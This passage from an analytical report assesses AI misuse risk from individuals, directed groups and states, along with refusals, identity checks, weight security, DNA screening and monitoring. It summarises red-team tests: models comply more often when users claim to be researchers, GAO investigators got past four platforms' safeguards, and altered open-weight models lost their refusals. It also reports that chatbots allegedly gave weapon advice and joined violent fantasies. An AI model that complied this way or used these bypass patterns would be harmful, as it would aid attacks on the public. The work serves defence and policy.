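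Righetti's model covers only individuals, so it can't show whether they pose a greater risk than groups or states. He chose individuals partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which gives AI more room to make a difference. He suggests treating his figure as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI of that ability. Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the model based on steps, think the field focuses too heavily on lone individuals making viruses. In a passage quoted in almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they warn that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

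### Which guess decides the ranking

Critics can fairly object that all these numbers are guesses. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached vastly different conclusions from similar models of nuclear terrorism. In a survey published by Senator Richard Lugar in 2005, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. Even in hindsight, whether such an attack happened depends on what counts as one, because insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in truck bombs during those years.

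Multiplying the four numbers in the formula compounds their errors. If each number could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 81. Errors in opposite directions would often partly cancel out, but experts who share the same assumptions may all be wrong in the same direction.

Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts find where they disagree. The invented example supports them. If states attempted a mass attack once in 2,000 years instead of once in 200, expected deaths with AI would be 70 for individuals, 48 for groups and 27 for states, which reverses the original order. History can hardly settle which rate is right, because 80 years without such an attempt would have a 67 percent chance at the higher rate and a 96 percent chance at the lower one.

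Other guesses matter much less. Raising individuals' chance of escaping detection from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the deaths expected from individuals with AI from 70 to 90, which still ranks them second to states if states make attempts at the original rate. Better intelligence about governments' intentions would therefore do more to settle the ranking by total risk than a more precise estimate of how often the police catch individuals.

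The most important guess in estimating marginal risk is how much AI improves an individual's chance of completing the whole attack. When tests cover only single steps, researchers have to assume how the gains combine. Trials in which novices attempt a complete but harmless project would measure the combined gain directly, although they could not test whether the participants would want to kill anyone.

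## Capability controls against each kind of actor

A capability control limits who can get dangerous AI capabilities or the materials needed to use them in an attack. AI companies run some of these controls, and governments and makers of synthetic DNA run others. A control that stops a student may barely slow a government, so it matters which kind of actor it was designed to stop.

### The attackers that developers plan for

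Zhang's survey covers twelve developers' safety policies as they stood on 21 April 2026. The table lists the weakest and strongest attackers that some of these policies mention, for either CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

| Developer and date of policy | Weakest attacker described | Strongest attacker described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Experts and professional hackers |
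| Anthropic, April 2026 | People with a basic technical background | Well-resourced and well-staffed actors |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Meta, April 2026 | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Groups with extensive resources |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Low-skilled actors | Well-resourced experts |
| Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, 2024 to 2025 | None | None |

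AI companies tend to describe beginners more precisely than stronger attackers. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, describes a person with only introductory biology experience. Zhang complains that companies describe stronger attackers with phrases such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, so nobody can check whether a test matched the attacker.

Only Google DeepMind's descriptions name states as attackers. None of the twelve policies separates attackers by who gives them orders, so directed groups have no category of their own. ISWAP's AI units, for example, were small enough to count as cells, but they had foreign trainers and supplied an army. The policy of Magic, an American developer of coding models, comes closest to describing a sponsored attacker. Its example is someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars' worth of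 computing. Nearly all the European terrorist plots in the study that Zhang cites cost less than a twentieth of that amount.

Ten of the twelve policies date from 2025 or earlier, although Anthropic and Meta had both issued new versions within three weeks of the survey. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, have published little about which attackers they worry about. They need to plan ahead more than most companies do, because they cannot correct a mistake after releasing a model's weights.

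CBRN weapons and hacking trigger extra safeguards in nearly all the policies, but terrorism with ordinary weapons gets less attention. According to GNET, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for extremist content and Anthropic included extremism in its tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but neither company defined the term. Google's document for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has turned two of its descriptions into capability thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and use them. CB-2 covers stronger actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, and novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In Sandbrink's terms, CB-1 is mainly about an increase in the number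 of people able to attack, while CB-2 is mainly about an increase in the harm an attack could do.

Anthropic has taken precautions against the first danger since May 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people with basic scientific training this kind of help, so it released the model with stronger filters and tighter security for its weights. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2.

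The two definitions leave out an expert team that uses AI to make a known weapon sooner. Such a team would be more skilled than the people in CB-1 but would not be making the novel weapon in CB-2. This gap matters because Anthropic also said in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. The filters Anthropic introduced with novices in mind would still apply to an expert team using a hosted model, but experts are better able to get round them.

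### Refusals under test

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run filters, separate programs on the provider's computers that check requests and answers and block some of them.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports on a July pilot in which the organisation sent almost 2,500 requests to 27 models. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), by the organisation's executive director, gives more detail. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight and four were closed. Each test was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The testers judged whether an answer was useful by comparing it with what a competent person could find by searching the web.

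The models refused 57 percent of requests outright. In another 15 percent, they began with a refusal or warning and then answered in full. About a third of all responses gave usable help, but that figure includes the two models with their refusal training removed. If every model received the same number of requests and those two always gave usable help, the other 25 did so about 28 percent of the time.

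The models refused most often on obvious subjects. They refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley says activities like these take up terrorist organisations' days. If so, safeguards designed to stop a novice from learning how to build a bomb still let directed groups get much of the help they want.

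The models' compliance also depended heavily on what users said about themselves. They complied with 17 percent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose, and with 42 percent of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Such refusals can stop an angry person who announces a plan, but are much less useful against a trained operator.

Hadley calls the pilot's figures a lower bound, because real users can ask again. But the pilot covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse, so the average across all of them could be higher or lower. The pilot also weighted all models equally, regardless of how many people use each one.

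The organisation ran a larger test in October, with 627 requests and 134 models. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice and two provisionally passed. Users who said they were terrorists received a usable response just under 2 percent of the time, compared with 16.9 percent for those who claimed to be safety researchers.

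CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) explains that a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. This is a severe standard. If 300 of the requests concerned such subjects, a model that answered only one in 500 of them on average would still have had a 45 percent chance of failing. The standard is appropriate for assessing the risk from an attacker who needs a single answer and keeps asking, but it shows very little about how often a typical request succeeds.

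The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested what persistent people could obtain from AI platforms. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini as they were in spring 2026. Investigators sought plans for a mass-casualty bombing from two of the platforms, chosen at random, and plans for an attack on the electrical grid from the other two. All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past the safeguards every time and had a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours.

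GAO considered the plans largely viable after research, site visits and interviews with experts. However, WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that one plan showed roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO investigators used outside sources and their own experience as well as AI to assemble the plans. OpenAI objected that GAO had not always separated ChatGPT's contributions from the rest. Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over ordinary web searches, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring a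 speed advantage was outside its scope. It also agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms.

The investigation is therefore good evidence that determined professionals could get past the safeguards, but weak evidence about uplift. By the time GAO released the report on 18 November, the companies had newer models. OpenAI had rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra, and said that this model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. GAO's report includes no outside verification of this result. Rerunning old requests also cannot show what a persistent investigator would have tried next.

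Even a good safeguard can fail against someone who keeps trying. If it blocks 95 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once. Companies therefore use several safeguards together. Three that each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests would together miss only one in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten if the same disguise worked against all three.

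### Checking users and withholding models

An identity check gives a provider better evidence that a user is a researcher than the user's own claim. The provider can ask for an identity document, confirm where the person works and give approved users answers that it withholds from others. Zhang notes that a company's policy may restrict a model to verified users once the model crosses one capability threshold, and withhold it from the public entirely once it crosses a higher one.

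Identity checks are most likely to stop self-recruited individuals who have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them, and some may give up rather than leave their names. An insider already has credentials. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, could have passed almost any check, and so could Zhang's radicalised microbiologist. A directed group can look for a qualified recruit, and a government can supply real documents from a real institute. Resellers weaken the control further, as the scientists who used Claude for chikungunya research showed.

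Companies can also withhold their strongest models. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. This can stop all three kinds of actor until someone steals the model, misuses a partner's access or releases an equally capable one. In the meantime, defenders can use it to find and repair software flaws, and those repairs will still protect people when attackers get a similar model. Biology offers fewer such repairs because developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than updating a program.

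Restrictions also hinder legitimate researchers. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and 10 of them are planning an attack. A filter that stops 95 percent of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everyone else will stop nine or ten attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. Some of those users may be working on vaccines or treatments. Identity checks can restore access for many of them, but probably work better for staff at famous universities than for researchers who are independent or work at institutions the AI company does not recognise.

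### Protecting the weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the provider's filters and identity checks. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) classifies such thieves on the five-level scale that Murray and colleagues later borrowed.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days and up to 1,000 dollars |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks and up to 10,000 dollars |
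| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months and up to 1 million dollars |
| 4 | Leading cyber institutions on standard operations | A hundred specialists, a year and up to 10 million dollars |
| 5 | The most capable institutions on top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years and up to 1 billion dollars |

Most self-recruited individuals belong at the first two levels, but one who works for an AI company belongs at the third. Directed groups could reach the third level by hiring criminals or recruiting an employee. Leading states operate at the fourth and fifth, and RAND thought companies would probably need government help to resist the fifth. Such security is one of the few controls that can make a large difference to a state, if the state cannot build or download a comparable model.

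Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to argue that it does not need its strongest security against the CBRN risk it describes. It says the low-to-medium resourced actors who would gain most from AI are unlikely to pose a serious threat of stealing a model protected at the third level. This argument is reasonable if each attacker has to steal the model personally. But a criminal syndicate or government could steal the weights and publish or sell them, and a novice would then only have to download a copy.

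### What open weights change

Malicious actors don't need to steal a model if its developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Zhang cites an older estimate of six months to a year. If the four-month lag holds for a dangerous ability, a company that withholds that ability in January can expect a downloadable model to match it around May.

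The lag probably differs between dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, on a 32-step cyberattack. Hadley reports that the model reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems averaged 28.5. On OpenAI's biology test in August 2025, by contrast, the company's open-weight model did almost as well as its best closed one.

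A delay of four months is less useful against patient attackers. A quarter of the American terrorism cases that Zhang examined involved at least 286 days of planning, so those plotters could have started with an older model and obtained a better one before they attacked. A state programme can wait much longer. Limits on hosted models can still help, but only if defenders use the extra time.

As released, open-weight models can refuse harmful requests as reliably as closed ones. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked alongside Claude as the safest in the July pilot. But someone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by altering its weights. According to TechCentral.ie's *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 in its standard version and about 3 after someone removed its safeguards. All 13 altered models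 in the October test failed. Removing refusals can also make a model less capable, so an altered model may comply with more requests but give less useful answers.

TechCentral.ie reports that the testers found more than 29,000 repositories promoting uncensored models on Hugging Face. Some are probably variants of the same model, and many people want an uncensored model for reasons unrelated to violence. Still, an individual does not need the skill to remove safeguards if someone else has already removed them.

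Hadley does not want to ban open models, because hospitals, companies and governments can run them on their own computers, keep their data private and avoid depending on a foreign provider. He wants developers to test, before releasing a model, how easily others can remove its safeguards, and to consider restricting or cancelling the release if the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is highly capable. He says he knows of no major open-weight release that has published such a test, but he seems to overlook OpenAI, which, according to Zhang, published an assessment of how its open-weight models could behave after tampering. The assessment concluded that releasing them could add new biological risks.

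Governments have less control over open-weight releases than over hosted services. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies recognise restrictions on such releases as one of the strongest available safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. The two government institutes published their assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

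Other proposals target downloadable models. The National reports that Tech Against Terrorism wants sites that host models to keep unsafe altered versions out of search results and require users to verify their identity before accessing them. This could discourage casual users, but it would not affect copies people already have. The organisation also recommends removing hazardous knowledge from training data. Disabling a model's refusals would then not expose that knowledge, although a skilled team could train the model on the missing material. Removing the knowledge could also make the model less useful to legitimate scientists.

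### Attackers who keep using ordinary chatbots

Many known attackers have used ordinary chatbots, which is one reply to concerns about open weights. Livelsberger consulted ChatGPT before the Las Vegas explosion, and former Boko Haram members named several leading commercial products. Researchers linked to governments used Claude through resellers even though open-weight models were available. TechCentral.ie reports that the October research found no evidence of extremist organisations using the altered tools, apart from one extremist chatbot. If attackers keep choosing convenient tools, better safeguards on hosted models could stop some of them even though alternatives exist.

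The known cases probably exaggerate this preference. Police can find records of a conversation with a hosted chatbot more easily than evidence that someone used a local model. Attackers may also stay with hosted models only because those models still answer them. The Taiwanese hacker Acronis described, for example, turned to local models after commercial ones refused to help.

Hadley argues that open-weight models without safeguards suit terrorists because they are accessible, cheap, simple and hard to detect. This argument is more convincing for small models than for the strongest ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes half a byte, they fill 1.4 terabytes, about ten times the memory of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. Most individuals cannot run such a model at home, but a well-funded group could rent the hardware, and a government could buy it. A criminal service could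 also run it for customers who have neither the money nor the skill.

Refusals can therefore be useful even when they only push attackers to weaker models or more difficult setups. They would lose much of that value if someone offered a powerful unrestricted model through an ordinary website.

### Controls on DNA and chips

Some controls work even if an attacker has an unrestricted AI model. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is and why they want it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to do both. In many countries this screening is voluntary, so its value depends on how many suppliers take part.

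DNA screening is most useful against someone who has the skill to assemble a virus but no supply of the materials. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial did not face this obstacle because the organisers gave them what they needed. Screening would not stop a scientist who already works with a dangerous organism, or anyone making a chemical weapon or bomb. A directed group might obtain material through allies or a legitimate laboratory. A government can make its own DNA or exempt its laboratories from the screening rules.

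AI could also make screening harder. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter the sequences of toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's developers then improved it, and it caught most of the altered sequences that were likely to work. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. Making and using one would still require laboratory skill, so this problem concerns expert teams more than novices.

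Chip export controls target states and the companies within them. The American restrictions on chip sales to China began in October 2022 and also cover equipment for making chips. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, so restrictions can delay a government that wants to build its own. Because running a finished model takes far fewer chips, the controls do much less to stop a government from using a downloaded or stolen model, or a copy trained on a hosted model's answers.

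These restrictions could also affect individuals indirectly. Several of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. If a chip shortage slowed those companies, open-weight models might fall further behind hosted ones, and limits on hosted models would then stay effective for longer against every kind of actor. But China's support for its own chipmakers could weaken this effect over time.

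The table gives estimates of what each control can do by itself. These are judgements, because nobody has tested all the controls against all three kinds of actor.

| Control | Self-recruited individual | Directed group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Stop some beginners, but few persistent users | Cause delay; trained operators often get through | Cause inconvenience if the state uses hosted models |
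| Identity-checked access | Stops many outsiders, but not qualified insiders | Makes the group find a credible recruit or account | Weak, because the state can supply genuine credentials |
| Withholding the strongest models | Strong until a similar model becomes available | Strong until a similar model becomes available | Useful unless the state builds or steals one |
| Security of model weights | Stops amateurs; insiders are harder to stop | Strong against most groups | Important, but very difficult against leading states |
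| Not publishing weights | Strong if other developers also hold back | Strong if other developers also hold back | Useful mainly against states that cannot build their own model |
| Screening of DNA orders | Strong for people who must buy DNA from companies that screen | Moderate, depending on allies and laboratories | Weak |
| Chip export controls | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Slow the training of new models more than the use of existing ones |

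## Monitoring and reporting for each kind of actor

Some attackers get past every control on what an AI model will do and who can use it. AI companies can still catch them by monitoring use of the model for signs of harmful intent and acting on what they find. This works only on hosted models, and it prevents an attack only if someone who recognises the danger warns someone who can intervene.

### From a flag to a police report

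According to the Romanian news site Digi24, ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day, far more than people could read. Software checks conversations and flags those that suggest violence, weapons work or hacking. Employees review flagged conversations and can ban the user. The company then has to decide whether to tell the police, and whether to give other companies the details they need to recognise the same person.

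A ban is quick, but the user can open another account or switch to another chatbot, and the company may no longer see what they are planning. Police can question the user, look for weapons or make an arrest, if they can work out who the user is. Sharing details with other companies helps them spot a user who moves between services. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, notes that malicious activity seldom stays on one platform and describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model.

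Anthropic says it disrupted every operation described in its September 2026 report and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate". The right recipient depends on the actor, because police can visit a teenager in their own country but can't arrest an intelligence officer in Moscow.

### What each kind of actor leaves to find

Self-recruited individuals often leave a record of long, personal conversations. The American magazine Mother Jones interviewed specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a troubled person is likely to become violent. One had seen about half a dozen recent cases in which technical information from a chatbot made insecure people feel powerful. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, described vulnerable people who look for validation while also researching weapons or ways around surveillance. A single account can therefore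 reveal a grievance, a motive and a plan, but the provider cannot see whether the user owns a gun or has threatened a classmate.

Operators working for a directed group have less reason to confide in a chatbot, particularly if they are passing on other people's questions, as ISWAP's AI units did. But their accounts may be linked by a shared payment card, device or network. A question that a model refuses on one account may soon reappear on another. An operator may also use one account to ask about rifles, drones and motorcycles in the same week, on behalf of fighters with different jobs.

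Anthropic connected the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates by comparing their methods and aims. One operator used at least three aliases and left a server address and login details exposed. The same kind of comparison could reveal a group that has a commander.

State operators leave traces in the infrastructure they use and the way they work. In the Russian espionage campaign GTG-20006, AI agents chose and registered domain names, set up servers to send deceptive emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The operators scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. They also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Security companies may already know some of the servers, and months of interest in the same ministries and drone makers suggest a customer with political aims. Warning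 those targets is usually more useful than reporting the operators to their local police.

### The decision on the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's leaders decided the case fell below the company's threshold, a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm to others. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people.

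The outcome does not prove that the decision was unreasonable in June. The reviewers may have seen many similar conversations from people who never hurt anyone. But victims' families say in a lawsuit that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", as Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*. That label may have come from a broad category in the software, so it does not show that anyone at OpenAI had found a real plan.

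The threshold's requirement that violence be imminent is harder to defend. The attack was about eight months away, and planning took longer than that in a quarter of the American terrorism cases that Zhang examined. Police have the most time to act when an attack is still distant, but under this requirement the company would wait to report it until it was close.

The opposite problem arose in the case of Phoenix Ikner, whom prosecutors accuse of a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes chat logs in which he asked ChatGPT how to operate his shotgun about three minutes before the first shots. By then the danger was imminent, but no reviewer could have read the message, called the police and got officers there in time. His earlier conversations had included suicidal thoughts and questions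 about what happens to school shooters in court. The article also reports that OpenAI identified an account associated with him shortly after the attack and gave information to the police.

In Tumbler Ridge, the ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, because she had a second account that OpenAI discovered only after police had named her publicly. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers allegations by Mother Jones that the chatbot advised her on weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If those dates are right, some of the most alarming conversations probably took place after the ban.

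Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A report from OpenAI would have given them a second reason for concern, and they might have asked about guns in the house. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the attack could have been prevented, but Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns against assuming that one report would certainly have stopped it. The evidence supports Bruno's caution, but a report can be worth making even when it is not certain to prevent an attack.

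### What OpenAI and lawmakers changed

OpenAI wrote to Canadian ministers later in February. According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company had loosened its threshold "several months ago" so that reviewers could refer a user to police even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI said that under the new rules it would have referred the account it banned in June.

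OpenAI did not tell Global News exactly when it had changed the rules. If the change came before the attack, the company could have reviewed users it had already banned. The government later asked it to review old cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, to reassess its automated thresholds periodically and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

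In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. No court has yet decided whether the company is legally responsible.

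California's Supreme Court considered a similar question about therapists in 1976. It ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A therapist, however, knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant. OpenAI's reviewers saw a stranger's words, and the threats they see often have no named victim.

Canada's government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, on 10 June 2026. The first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada requires a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct them to a crisis service staffed by people. This might help a distressed individual, but a militant commander or an intelligence officer would ignore it.

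The bill would require chatbot companies to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying police, how often they have done so and in what circumstances. They would have to publish most of this information, but not the circumstances of individual notifications. The bill does not expressly require them to notify police, though regulations could add further duties. Social media companies would have to keep violent extremist content for a year after blocking it, but the chatbot sections contain no similar duty to preserve conversations that police might need later.

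British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but wanted a national threshold for reporting credible threats (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026, *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*). In September she also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

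The bill was still before Parliament that month, and Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* says setting up the regulator would take 18 months. According to Mondaq's *Bill C-34*, the duties would apply only to services above a user threshold that the government has not yet set. They would also cover chatbots that can imitate human relationships, so they may do more about lonely users than about hackers who run AI agents.

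### Banned users who asked about biological weapons

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make or use biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). One user was interested in altering the measles virus so that vaccines would not stop an outbreak. Employees thought even high school biology students could follow some of the answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the users to the authorities. American law did not require OpenAI to report them.

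Some of the users behind these hundreds of requests were probably curious, writing fiction or testing the model's safeguards, rather than planning an attack. The laboratory trial with novices also showed that clear instructions do not make someone a competent virologist. But specialists could examine a few hundred users one by one, so once OpenAI had found them, it could not use the volume of requests as an excuse.

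Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a digest of earlier Wall Street Journal coverage, reports that OpenAI refers 15 to 30 cases to police in a typical year. Some employees wanted the company to refer more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

An imminence test works even less well for biological weapons than for shootings, because making a biological weapon can take months or years. The greater possible harm also justifies acting on a smaller probability. If a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills eight people is enough to justify a report, so is a one in 1.25 million chance of an attack that kills 10,000. But applied mechanically, this rule could send police to the home of any student who asks a strange question about measles. Companies need an intermediate step, such as review by a biosecurity specialist who can look at the whole account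 and consult public health or intelligence officials before anyone gives the police a name.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and 120 of them are planning attacks. A filter that catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of everyone else would find 108 attackers, but it would also flag about 120,000 innocent people. Because attackers are so rare, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged user, checking one week's flags would take about 500 full-time employees.

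Waiting for another warning sign can help. The table compares one flag with two.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attackers found | Innocent users flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 108 | About 120,000 | 0.09% |
| Two flags, with independent errors | 97 | 12 | 89% |
| Two flags, if a tenth of wrongly flagged users trigger the filter again | 97 | 12,000 | 0.8% |

The second row is too optimistic for individuals. A novelist who triggers the filter with one murder scene will probably write another, and a depressed teenager may describe the same fantasy every night without intending to act on it. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that any such system must decide who is role-playing, who is discussing a fantasy and who may be serious. A new kind of evidence, such as a purchase or a worried call from a parent,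 can settle that even when more pages of the same conversation do not.

When attackers work in a group, a provider can combine evidence from several accounts. Suppose the 120 attackers belong to 24 groups with five accounts each, and they divide their requests so that the filter has only a 50 percent chance of flagging each account. If the provider knows which accounts belong together and acts when the filter flags at least two of the five, it finds 81 percent of the groups. Even if all the other users also belonged to sets of five, only about 24 innocent sets would reach that threshold.

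This calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but an office of security researchers could trigger several flags at once. Linking the accounts is a bigger problem. Boko Haram's factions used chatbots from several companies, so each company may have seen only one or two of the accounts. Companies can link such accounts if they share account details. This can also help with individuals, as Van Rootselaar's second account shows, but most individuals have fewer accounts to link.

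Investigators looking for state actors can often avoid searching the whole user base. Suppose an intelligence agency gives a provider the addresses of servers used by a foreign intelligence service, and these lead to 1,000 accounts, ten of them hostile. The same filter would find nine of the ten and probably flag nobody else. A family's tip can narrow the search for an individual in the same way, but only if the family knows where to send it.

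### When the words don't reveal the purpose

Even with fewer false alarms, a company would not know what its users intend. In its five biology cases, for example, Anthropic could read the requests but could not distinguish legitimate research from hostile research. The bird flu research could help public health officials recognise a dangerous strain, or help someone create one. The chikungunya team worked through a military institute, but armies also study diseases to protect their soldiers.

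Concealment is also inconclusive. Some of the researchers reached Claude through unauthorised resellers, but a Chinese scientist with peaceful aims would need a reseller too, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. One researcher asked for vague progress reports, which could hide a weapons project or protect unpublished work from rivals.

The content of a conversation can reveal a lone individual's intentions more readily than a professional scientist's, because individuals sometimes state them. A professional scientist has no need to explain a project's purpose to a chatbot, and in a programme like Biopreparat may not even know it. Finding out who runs the laboratory and who pays for the work takes evidence from outside the conversation. Affiliation may also mislead, because most of the research that Anthropic linked to institutions in adversary states was ordinary civilian science.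 Reporting every scientist at such an institution would produce many suspects and very little evidence of weapons work.

### Privacy, wrongful reports and displacement

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and violent thoughts that they may never act on. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an official statement on the bill and constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects. An opinion article, The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that unclear duties and heavy fines will make companies overcomply. The concern is reasonable, because if failing to report can lead to a penalty and reporting an innocent person does not, a company's lawyers will recommend reporting.

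Wrongful reports can do lasting damage. Leyton-Brown cited systems for detecting child abuse images that had flagged parents who photographed their children in the bath, and people who struggled to get their names off no-fly lists. Stolen accounts can also lead to wrongful reports. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so a hasty report could have named the victim as the attacker.

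Human review reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them. In the example with 120,000 false alarms, suppose reviewers dismiss 99 percent of the innocent users and keep 90 percent of the attackers. Police would receive about 1,300 reports, of which about 97 concerned real attackers. Many people would accept 12 or 13 wrongful reports for each attacker if police handled the reports carefully. But if the filter flags different innocent people every week, police could receive more than 60,000 wrongful reports in a year while looking for the same 120 attackers, and would soon stop taking the reports seriously.

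Reporting may also drive attackers to open-weight models, which trail the best hosted ones by months. Suppose reporting raises the chance of stopping an attacker who uses a hosted model from 10 to 30 percent, and attackers who switch to open-weight models are never stopped. Reporting would then stop more attackers if fewer than two-thirds of them switched. Individuals would probably be less likely to switch than groups, since many people in a crisis use whichever chatbot they already have. A government with its own computers could switch most easily.

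These are reasons to report specific, serious threats of violence even when no attack is imminent, but not to report every disturbing conversation, which Bruno says would threaten privacy and overwhelm police. In less certain cases, a company can consult outside specialists, preserve the records and look for the user's other accounts before giving anyone's name to the police. An independent regulator could check a sample of the cases a company decided not to report, which would reveal missed warnings more reliably than waiting for attacks.

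### Watching for actors whom providers cannot see

Someone who uses an open-weight model on their own computer may still talk to friends. Most of the lone attackers Gill and his colleagues studied had told family or friends about their intentions. Families are more likely to report such remarks if doing so can bring medical help as well as an arrest. Schools, doctors and religious communities may also notice changes in a person that no chatbot company can see, but someone has to combine their observations.

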